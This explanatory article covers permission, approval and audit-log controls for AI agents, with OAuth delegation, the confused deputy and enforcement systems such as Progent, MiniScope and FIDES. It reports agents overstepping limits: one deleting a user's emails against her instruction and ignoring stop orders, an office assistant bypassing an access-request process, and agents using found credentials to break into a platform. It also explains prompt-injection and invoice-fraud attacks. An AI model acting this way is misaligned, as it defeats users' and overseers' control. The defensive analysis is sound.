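# Permission, Approval and Logging Requirements for AI Agents That Act in Software

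## What permission, approval and logging mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software. Agents send email, edit files, fill in web forms, move money and prepare medical orders, using accounts that belong to a person or an organisation. The deployer is the organisation that sets up an agent, gives it access and answers for its use. Permission, approval and logging requirements are meant to keep an agent's actions within what someone authorised. A permission is a rule, set in advance, on whether the agent may take an action. An approval is a decision on a specific action or plan, made before the agent carries it out. An audit log is a record of who did what, when and on whose authority, kept so that others can check it.

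### An instruction and an enforced limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an AI agent trash and archive hundreds of messages in her inbox after she had told it to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders by chat. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with the case. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". When the deletions began, she sent three orders to stop from her phone between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the commands kept running. She stopped the agent by running to the computer and, as Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety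 researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports, killing every process on it.

The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. In compaction, the software replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary because the conversation has grown too long for the model to take in. But when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. Her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of whether the instruction was still in the model's input during the deletions.

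Yan concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. An instruction is part of the text that the model reads, and it makes some actions more likely and others less likely. An enforced limit is set in a component outside the model and works the same way whether the model has kept, lost or misread the instruction. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explaining that the program rather than the model enforces permission rules, and that written instructions shape what the model attempts without changing what the program allows. OpenClaw calls the guardrails in its prompts "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to other parts of the software, which the user can switch off.

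After the deletions, the agent wrote Yue's rule into its memory file and called it a hard rule. The rule was still an instruction, because the next session would load the file as text for the model to read and nothing in the mail connection had changed.

A rule blocks only the actions it matches, so it can fail to stop an action it was meant to prevent. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, won't block the same operation if an extra option is placed between "git" and "push".

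### From a request to an action

A person gives the agent a request in ordinary language, and the model turns it into a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which is a single request to other software to read, write, send, pay or run something. The model does not carry out the call itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The program that hosts the model shows it a list of tools, the model responds with a structured call, and the host carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model uses to work out its next step. This loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

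Yue's screenshot shows a few of the agent's turns. One command searched the inbox for up to twenty messages. Others included the model's notes to itself to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and to keep looping until everything old was gone. No person had written or read those commands before they ran.

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that can allow, change or block a tool call after the model writes it and before the host carries it out. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that agents use to discover and call tools. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tools. It applies the user's rules to each call, then forwards the call, asks the user or blocks it.

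Ordinary automation is easier to govern because its actions are written down before it runs. If a mail filter deletes newsletters after thirty days, anyone who reads the rule can work out what will happen to a given message. Surapani and colleagues contrast earlier software agents, which worked with a predefined set of actions, with current ones, which choose tools from written descriptions and change course as results come in. The choice of tools is also growing, and they cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories. According to Yan, no central authority verifies that a tool's description fully covers its effects.

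The model's judgements can also vary on identical input. Yan had a model classify twenty tools by what they do, ten times each. The labels never changed for the ten clear cases, but the action labels varied between runs for five of the ten difficult ones. The test doesn't give a general error rate, because it measured classification rather than an agent's behaviour at work, and Yan picked the tools for contrast. Such variation may still limit what a trial run can establish. Weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox gave Yue little evidence of how the agent would behave on the real one.

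Overreach is any action beyond what the user asked for, whatever the cause, so it can happen without an attacker. In Yan's study, a simulated assistant given a day of travel errands also called the airport to confirm a flight and read recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget. The user had not requested either action, though both might seem helpful.

### Before, at and after the action

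Permission applies before the agent acts, and it is meant to prevent access that the agent should not have for the task at all. Claude Code's rules take the three forms now common in such products: allow, ask and deny. The user or deployer writes them in advance. This lets them cover whole classes of action, but whoever writes a rule has not yet seen the specific cases it will apply to.

Approval happens after the agent has prepared a call but before the call runs. It is meant to catch an action that is of a permitted type but wrong in the particular case, such as an email addressed to the wrong person. An "ask" rule in the permission settings leaves the decision to this step. Approval counts as an enforced limit only if the software holds the action until the person answers and, if the person approves, runs the action they saw. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how this works for commands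 on the user's machine. Each approval applies to an exact command, a later change to the command voids it, and the software refuses by default if it cannot reach anyone to ask. A separate OpenClaw default, which the project describes as intentional, turns the prompts off for a single trusted user, but this does not establish how Yue had set up her own copy. Even an enforced approval depends on the person's attention, which declines as prompts pile up (approval fatigue).

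The software logs the agent's actions as they happen. The log cannot prevent a failure, but when permission and approval have both let one through, people can use it to find the damage, undo what they can and establish who was responsible. Yue's case shows the need for a log, because the explanations conflict. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletions to an agent that ignored a safety rule, whereas Yue believes the model no longer had the rule in front of it. A record of the text the model was working from at each deletion would settle the question. OpenClaw does keep session transcripts on the user's disk, but an agent that can run commands on that disk may be able to alter them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports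 that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called for an end-to-end audit of what went wrong and who is responsible, so that companies can no longer say that the algorithm did it.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

Least privilege means granting only the access that a task needs. The principle is much older than language models, and it would have protected Yue's inbox without any approval prompt. The agent only needed to read messages to suggest which ones to delete. With read-only access, its delete calls would have failed even if it had lost its instruction or planned to trash everything.

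The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a mail filter, because the model picks its tools during the task and the deployer has to guess in advance which ones it will need. Limiting access also makes a general assistant less convenient, and its selling point is how much it can reach. OpenClaw advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it with experience.

Prompt injection is another reason to give an agent narrow access. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content that the agent reads divert it from its user's task. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page or an email through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from content. An inbox is especially risky because the agent has authority over it and any stranger can put text into it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* points out that restricting who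 may instruct the agent does not help, because the hostile text can arrive inside a message that the user asked the agent to read.

Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which an attack succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The same page cites published results in which human attackers who adapted to leading defences succeeded more than 80% of the time. Even a 0.5% success rate is worrying for an agent that reads all of a business's email, since an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

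### Where the person stands

A human is in the loop when the agent cannot go ahead without that person's decision. A human is on the loop when they watch the agent act and can step in. Humans are out of the loop when nobody watches the agent's actions as they happen, and people learn of them from a log or from the consequences.

Whether a user is in, on or out of the loop depends on what the software enforces, and the user can be wrong about it. Yue thought she was in the loop because she had told the agent to wait for her. The software didn't block the deletions, so she was at best on the loop, and only while she could interrupt. Her messages had no effect, so she was out of the loop until she reached the computer. A user is on the loop only if there is a stop control that works without the model's cooperation, and if actions are slow or reversible enough for stopping to matter. Yan suggests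 a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. Many products now also put an automated reviewer between the agent and the user. This reviewer is a model that decides in a person's place whether an action may go ahead, so the person is in the loop only for the cases it refers to them.

### Four sources of requirements

A deployer who asks what it must do about all this will meet demands of very different force.

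| Source | Who issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Legislatures, and regulators with power to make rules | Fines, orders, liability in court |
| Supervisory guidance | The authority that oversees a sector | Hard questions at inspection; the authority may treat the lapse as evidence of breaking the underlying law |
| Voluntary standards | Standards bodies and public institutes | Nothing directly; possibly a lost contract or certificate |
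| Product policy | The company or project that makes the agent or the software it acts in | The product blocks the action, or the vendor closes the account |

Requirements can move up the table by gaining legal authority. A voluntary standard binds a firm that has promised in a contract to follow it, and a court may treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Product policy has the least legal authority of the four but the most immediate effect, because only it operates on each tool call as it happens. Vendors can also change it at will. For example, Anthropic chooses Claude Code's default approval mode and can remotely disable the mode that uses an automated reviewer. A deployer that is legally required to have a person approve certain actions therefore cannot meet that duty by pointing to a vendor's default setting.

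### An invoice with a false bank account

The following sections use one example. A company has an agent with access to its mailbox, supplier records and bank. An employee asks the agent to deal with the day's invoices. One email, written by a fraudster, carries an invoice for $4,800 from a real supplier, for goods that did arrive, but the bank account in the email is the fraudster's. The agent reads the email, prepares the payment and sends a confirmation.

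The agent did what the employee asked, so this is not overreach. The fraud needs only a false account number, not prompt injection, so there is no hidden command for a filter to find. A fraudster could go further and add one, such as an instruction to overwrite the supplier's stored bank details.

To stop this payment, a permission rule would have to check where the money is going. A rule that lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $5,000 would allow the payment if the software checks only the name and the amount. A rule that checks only which tool the agent is calling would also allow it, because the calls that pay the fraudster and the supplier differ in a single field. Least privilege helps less here than it did with Yue's inbox, since this task requires both reading mail and paying. The payment also raises a question of delegation, which is whether it uses the employee's authority or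 the company's.

An approval step would have to show the discrepancy to someone who can recognise it. A request that shows only the supplier's name and $4,800 is likely to be approved, and a careful approver who checks the email will find the same false account number there. The approver needs to see the account that the company paid last time, or some other source that the fraudster does not control. The payment sent to the bank must then match the one that the approver saw.

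The company needs the log when the real supplier asks for its money. The log would have to show that the account number came from the email and not from the supplier records, what the approver had on screen, and under whose authority the payment went out. The company needs this information quickly, while the bank may still be able to recall the transfer, and must be able to search for other payments to the same account.

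Sending the confirmation is a separate tool call with its own risk. If the invoice is fraudulent and the agent replies to the address that sent it, the agent tells the fraudster that the payment is on its way and does not notify the real supplier.

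## Whose authority an agent acts under

When an employee's agent sends a bank a $4,800 payment instruction, the bank sees the credential that the agent's software presents (a password, key or token), but not the employee or the model. Authentication checks the credential to establish which account is calling. Authorisation determines whether that account may take this particular action. The two nearly coincide when a person types a payment into a banking site, but they diverge with an agent, because one party asks for the task, a model chooses the action, and the software that holds the credential may serve many people at once.

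### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest arrangement is to give the agent the employee's own login. The receiving system then cannot reliably tell the agent's requests from the employee's. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. It includes agents that run on an employee's computer under that employee's account, an arrangement that developers find convenient but that gives the agent access to everything the employee can reach. The post warns that the practice undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that a person cannot credibly deny an action. For example, if an employee tells the bank that the agent made a payment, the bank's log cannot show whether that is true.

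A deployer can instead use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Several programs often share one. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs on a reused account with broad permissions. The agent places orders outside company policy and, during a data "fix", changes suppliers' bank details, which is a change an invoice fraudster would want. The finance system approves it automatically. The log would show only the service account, and disabling the account would also stop every other program that relies on it.

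The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and delegates some of the employee's authority to it. NIST favours this arrangement, with the agent's identity tied to the user or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Software would recheck that evidence at every critical operation, so that an administrator could isolate an altered agent without affecting the others.

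| Arrangement | What the receiving system sees | What someone can revoke | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own login | The person | The login or session, which may lock the person out too | The person |
| Shared service account | A program's account | The account, for every program that uses it | The service account |
| Own identity with delegated authority | The agent and the person it acts for | This agent, or this one grant | Both |

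The last row holds only if the receiving system reads and records both names. Surapani and colleagues looked at the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. These controls can restrict an agent to certain tools or roles, but the service that the agent calls receives the agent's identity without the limits that its human sponsor set.

An agent's identity also needs to be kept up to date. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain a payment tool without a change to its code, and Surapani and colleagues argue that adding the tool should require a new approval. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, has a related worry about identities that remain after their agents are gone.

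In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 28% of organisations said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure might be lower if they were tested on a batch of actions, because respondents were reporting what they believed about their own systems.

### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is the common standard for letting one application act for a user without learning the user's password. When an agent needs to act for an employee, its software sends the employee to an authorisation server, which issues credentials for the company's services. The server checks who the employee is and shows which permissions the agent is requesting, such as permission to read mail and request payments. The employee then consents or refuses.

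If the employee agrees, the server issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request. A token has a scope, which lists the kinds of operation it permits, and an expiry time. It can also specify its audience, the service that should accept it. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains a copy. NIST points to an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the caller to prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is of little use alone.

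Scopes limit an agent only coarsely. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which permits sending mail without specifying the recipient or the task. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the software request permission for something as specific as one payment of one amount to one account. Expiry is also an imperfect limit, since a token can remain valid after the task is finished or expire halfway through.

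When the agent hands part of the job to another agent or service, its software can present the token to the authorisation server and request a new one with a smaller scope, a shorter life and a single audience. The token exchange standard allows both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the employee, which creates the same problem as a borrowed login. Under delegation, it names the employee as the person represented and the agent as the party acting. In both cases, the server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower. A delegated token can also list the agents that held authority earlier in the chain, but the standard requires the receiving service to treat those names as information only and to base its decision on the employee and the current agent.

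The last step is revocation, in which the employee or an administrator withdraws the grant and the server stops issuing tokens under it. Tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, because many services check a token's signature without confirming with the server that it is still valid. The standard also does not tie the lifetime of an exchanged token to that of the original, so someone could cut off the main agent and leave its sub-agent able to pay for a while longer. This is a strong argument for lifetimes measured in minutes. Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several hand-offs as an open problem.

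### From the employee to the payment service

Suppose the company's main agent reads the invoices and passes each payment to a sub-agent, a second agent that does one part of the job. Authority should narrow at each hand-off, which Surapani and colleagues call attenuation. For the $4,800 invoice, it might look like this:

| Who holds the authority | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reading invoice mail, editing supplier records, paying up to $20,000 | When the employee changes jobs |
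| Main agent | Reading the day's invoices and the supplier records, requesting payments up to $5,000 | At the end of the day |
| Sub-agent | Requesting one payment of $4,800 for this invoice, with no access to mail | After ten minutes or one use |
| Payment service | Carrying out that payment to the account named in the token | On completion |

In practice, authority often does not narrow when an agent delegates a task. The main agent gives the sub-agent only a partial summary of the task, and the sub-agent's credential identifies the software but not the employee. The bank can then authenticate a request that is no longer tied to what the employee asked for. An older design, the macaroon, addresses part of this problem. It is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, such as a use limit or a named recipient, before passing it on. The receiving service must still be able to interpret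 the restrictions, and Surapani and colleagues treat the versions built for agents as early proposals.

Even perfectly narrowed permissions would not stop the false invoice from being paid. If the main agent copies the account number from the email into its request, the server issues a token for exactly one payment of $4,800 to the fraudster. To prevent this, a component outside the model has to take the number from the supplier records. Because the main agent cannot edit those records, a command hidden in the email cannot make it replace the stored number.

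### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user without that permission asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Every permission check passed because the compiler was allowed to write there.

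Agents are prone to the same failure because they combine a user's authority, a deployer's credentials and text from strangers in one task. Surapani and colleagues describe a case similar to the invoice example. A user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request, without the read-only limit, to a finance sub-agent that has a valid credential for making payments. The payment service can authenticate the caller, but it cannot detect that the request began with a stranger's email. A programmer could inspect and repair the fixed code in Hardy's compiler, whereas a model's choice depends on everything it has read.

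An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's involvement. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly. If the agent used a shared administrator account, such a change would look legitimate, and the log would not show who had wanted it.

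A valid credential shows that the caller holds something the authorisation server once issued, and perhaps that the requested operation falls within its scope, but not that a person chose the action or even gave the credential to this agent. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Biometric Update's report on Kantara, they found and used working credentials there.

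Some security researchers want to remove the spare authority. In an object-capability system, a program has no general permissions and can use only what someone gives it with the request. Hardy's user could have given the compiler only a file that the user could already write to, so the billing file would have been safe. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise in such a system, though they found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end. Their claim seems too strong for the invoice task. An agent that must both read strangers' mail and make payments legitimately holds both capabilities, and an instruction hidden in the mail can still influence the payments it makes.

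### Five layers of authority

To keep track of who may authorise what, Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers, numbered from 0 to 4:

- Layer 0 is the human user, or the person whose data is at stake. In the example this is the employee.
- Layer 1 is the deployer, here the company.
- Layer 2 is the main agent, which plans the work.
- Layer 3 is any sub-agent.
- Layer 4 is the set of tools and services at the end of the chain, including the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank.

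The review treats the human as the source of legitimate authority, which suits a personal assistant better than a company, because an employee's power to spend money comes from the employer. The review does recognize that a deployer may forbid what a user requests, and may also connect tools that a particular user has no right to use. A payment should go ahead only if the employee is entitled to make it and the company is willing to let an agent do so.

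While authority passes down the layers, information comes back up, as the fraudster's text does from the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask for two records at the moment of each tool call, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the request came from. The second record may show that a stranger's email supplied the account number for a payment that looks proper in the first.

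The chain is weakest where it crosses from one organisation to another, as it does at the bank. The bank may trust the company's software platform without knowing which employee authorised a request, or it may receive a token that proves access but doesn't record the chain. Surapani and colleagues find no settled answer on who may vouch for an agent's role, or on how quickly partners learn that someone has withdrawn a claim. If the company dismisses the employee at noon, the bank might still accept the agent's requests that afternoon. The two firms must also translate the company's policy on a task into permissions that the bank's software can apply, and decide how much of the chain the bank may see without exposing private information. It is also unclear whose evidence would be used to assign liability after a loss. Portable digital credentials could carry some of these facts between firms,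 but the rules for trusting and revoking them are immature.

Within a single firm, unregistered agents make it harder to tell whose authority an agent acts under. An employee may connect one with a personal grant or a shared key, and other systems can then identify only the key. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures encourage this, and recommend making registration easier than avoiding it.

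### The NCCoE's concept paper and what followed

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. Its draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would identify agents separately from people, control their access, link each one to a specific user, log its actions and track the origin of the data it acts on. OAuth is central to the plan, partly because it is already the main way the Model Context Protocol authorises agents.

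The paper imposes no requirements and consists largely of questions, including how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The project covers only agents inside enterprises and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it postpones much of the difficulty a bank faces when another company's agent contacts it.

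The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, said Galluzzo (2026), one of its writers, in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By Galluzzo's account, reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, most came with dozens of pages of attachments, and respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, though more favoured adapting them. Some respondents had a commercial stake in the answer, including SpruceID, which sells digital credential systems and said it responded because the questions are central to what it builds.

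NIST has since widened the work to consumer uses, where a business has little control over the agent that contacts it. The August blog post described the bad habits that respondents had reported, and on 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the principles together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that are always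 the same for the same facts.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The NCCoE plans to demonstrate working systems for companies and consumers, then publish a practice guide with build details. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, invites comments on a rolling basis. The "SI" in its title stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

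## How an agent's permissions are set and enforced

An enforcement point receives each tool call in full, so it can check whether a particular payment may go to a particular account. Access tokens are usually too coarse for this check.

### One tool call through an enforcement point

Developers can enforce an agent's permissions in the agent's own program, in a proxy between the agent and its tools, or in the service that carries out the action. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose own program calls a checking function before each tool runs. The function can cancel the tool call and return the reason to the model.

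Common toolkits for building agents let a developer choose which tools the model gets, but by default they do not check that each call, with its actual values, is authorised before running it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit and found this in all three. For example, an agent that has the payment tool can pay anyone unless the developer adds a check.

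For the $4,800 invoice, the model writes a call to a tool named "pay_supplier". The call's arguments, which are the values that tell the tool what to do, include an account number and an amount. The enforcement point holds the call, finds the rule for that tool and tests the arguments against its conditions. A short rule might look like this:

```
allow  pay_supplier
when   account is in the list of supplier accounts
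  and  amount <= 5000
  and  the time is before 18:00 today
else   block the call and return the reason to the agent
```

Suppose the agent tries two payments, one to the account the company has on file and one to the account in the fraudster's email.

| Condition | $4,800 to the account on file, 14:10 | $4,800 to the account in the email, 14:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Account is in the list | Yes | No |
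| Amount is at most $5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Time is before 18:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The call goes to the bank | The software blocks the call |

The list must hold account numbers, not just suppliers' names, and be inaccessible to the agent. The time must come from the enforcement point's own clock, since the model could write any date into an argument. The rule will also block a genuine supplier that has changed banks until someone updates the records. Whoever updates them has to tell a real change from a false one.

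Instead of blocking the second payment, the enforcement point could hold the call for approval and show a person both account numbers. It could also rewrite the call, replacing the account number from the email with the one on file. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that rewrites calls to remove personal data the task does not need. Changing the account number would pay the right supplier, but it would also hide a sign of fraud unless the software alerted someone.

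### How users and models set the rules

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and compares how each system specifies, derives and enforces its rules. Nearly all of the systems are research proposals.

Specification is what the user writes or selects. Six systems accept rules written in ordinary language. Five offer fixed choices, such as "always", "once" or "never", like a phone's permission settings. In another five, the user gives no explicit rules, and a model predicts permissions from the request and its context. The rest use security labels on data, structured rules or program code.

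Derivation turns the user's input into the rules that the software applies. Some systems use the input exactly as given, two translate it with ordinary code, and others rely on a model, which can make mistakes. It might turn "don't pay anyone new" into a rule that checks only the supplier's name, so a false invoice in a known supplier's name would pass.

Enforcement means checking the agent's actions as it works. Twelve systems do this deterministically, meaning the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. In several others, a model judges each action or writes new checking code for each request, and a prompt injection might mislead that model as well as the agent.

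Michael and Roesner surveyed systems for three qualities: low effort for the user, a formal specification and deterministic enforcement. A formal specification expresses rules in a precisely defined language, so that software can analyse them. Twelve systems aimed at low effort and eleven had some formal basis for their rules, but Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieved all three. This conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "fully", because they list a system called FORGE under all three headings. They also class Progent, described below, as a system whose users write the rules, but a model drafts them in the current version.

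None of the 21 systems had a mathematical proof that the code enforcing permissions does what the rules specify, which is called formal verification. Two had formal analyses of their designs, but not of their code. Michael and Roesner argue that a proof would be worth the effort because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent and limits all the untrusted parts. They also found that only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

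### Progent: rules on a tool's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an enforcement point built around rules much like the payment rule above. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an upper limit, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. The software first checks the rules that forbid the tool being called. If none applies, it looks for a rule that allows the call, and it blocks the call if it finds none. When a call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try another way to finish the task. The conditions cover only arguments, so the time limit in the payment rule would need separate code.

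Writing rules by hand for every task would be impractical. In Progent, a model drafts them from the user's request before the agent has read any outside content. As tools return results, the model can propose changes, and this gives an attacker an opening because a result may contain a prompt injection. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, the software applies the change automatically only if

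A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to an agent's permissions is a narrowing, and needs no approval, if the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Suppose an email from the user's colleague contains a to-do list that includes posting a summary on Slack. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, restricting messages to that name is a narrowing.

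Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted prompt injections. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and the agent still completed its legitimate tasks about as often. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a careful person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer's workload would be fairly light.

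The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer models are less vulnerable even without a defence. With Claude Sonnet 4, which has also been superseded, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The researchers also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

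The false invoice could be such an attack. If the first rules let the agent pay any account, a later change that allows payments only to the fraudster's account narrows the permissions, so the software applies it without approval. If the first rules allow no payments, adding that account expands the permissions, and the approver has to notice that the account number is wrong. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that no task-specific rule can override. A fixed ban on paying accounts outside the supplier records would stop the payment in both cases.

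The protection is therefore only as good as the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, noting that people make errors when they write rules by hand and that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules during an update. The solver now detects any loosening, but the approver can still accept it.

### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient set of permissions

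Progent relies on a person or a model to work out which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead computes them from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Each scope permits a set of methods, the individual operations a service offers, such as reading or deleting a message. MiniScope places one scope below another if the second permits everything the first does, which produces a hierarchy from narrow permissions to broad ones.

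The agent then submits its plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that would let the plan run. Let x_v be 1 if the software requests scope v and 0 if it does not, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that v permits. The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v

on the condition that every call in the plan falls under at least one requested scope. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose a plan needs methods A and B. One scope permits A and two other methods, a second permits B and two others, and a third permits A, B and two others. The narrowest scope for A and the narrowest for B together permit six methods, whereas the third scope alone permits four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 methods by more than one route through the hierarchy.

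In MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions. If its plan needs new ones, the system asks the user whether to allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse them. Another component then intercepts every call and adds the user's real credentials only if the permissions cover that call, so the agent never holds the credentials.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1–6% to task time. They also gave language models the same problem, with instructions to grant as little as possible. Commercial models from 2025 found the solver's answer 70–83% of the time, and open models found it 20–34% of the time. Most of the commercial models' errors were unsafe, granting permissions that were sufficient but too broad.

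Scope names can mislead, which is one reason to compute the scopes an agent needs rather than choose them by name. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" permits some methods that "Mail.ReadWrite" does not. A person or a model choosing by name could wrongly assume that "Mail.ReadWrite" covers them all.

The solver also showed that some products requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 methods, but its advertised actions needed only 32. The extra methods included changing and deleting email, although the connector was described as read-only. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they checked.

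Which set of permissions is smallest depends on the measure. MiniScope counts methods, so reading a label and deleting a message count equally unless a developer assigns them different weights. There may also be several smallest sets, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss this possibility. One set might expose a user's contacts and another the calendar, and a count of methods gives no reason to prefer either.

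MiniScope also cannot distinguish between two calls within the same scope. If the agent has permission to make payments, MiniScope allows payments to a fraudster's account as well as the supplier's. Zhu and colleagues chose coarse permissions to limit the number of confirmation prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users still had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

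### FIDES and CaMeL: tracking where data came from

The false account number came from a different source than the true one, and neither the amount nor the scope shows this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to every piece of data an agent handles. One label records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

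Before a consequential tool call, a policy engine outside the model checks the labels. A simple policy would block outgoing email once the model has read anything untrusted, because hidden instructions might have prompted the call. This is safe but very restrictive, because an agent that opened one message from a stranger could take no further consequential action in that task.

FIDES keeps untrusted content away from the main model where it can. It stores the content in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. If the main model needs a fact from the content, a second model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no. A number cannot contain an instruction, so the system can treat it as safer than free text.

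With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o than an agent with labels but no hidden variables, and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Both models are old, but the policies block attacks regardless of how well the model resists them. When Costa and colleagues switched the policies off, attacks got through. With no policies in force, the hidden variables lowered task completion by 6.3%.

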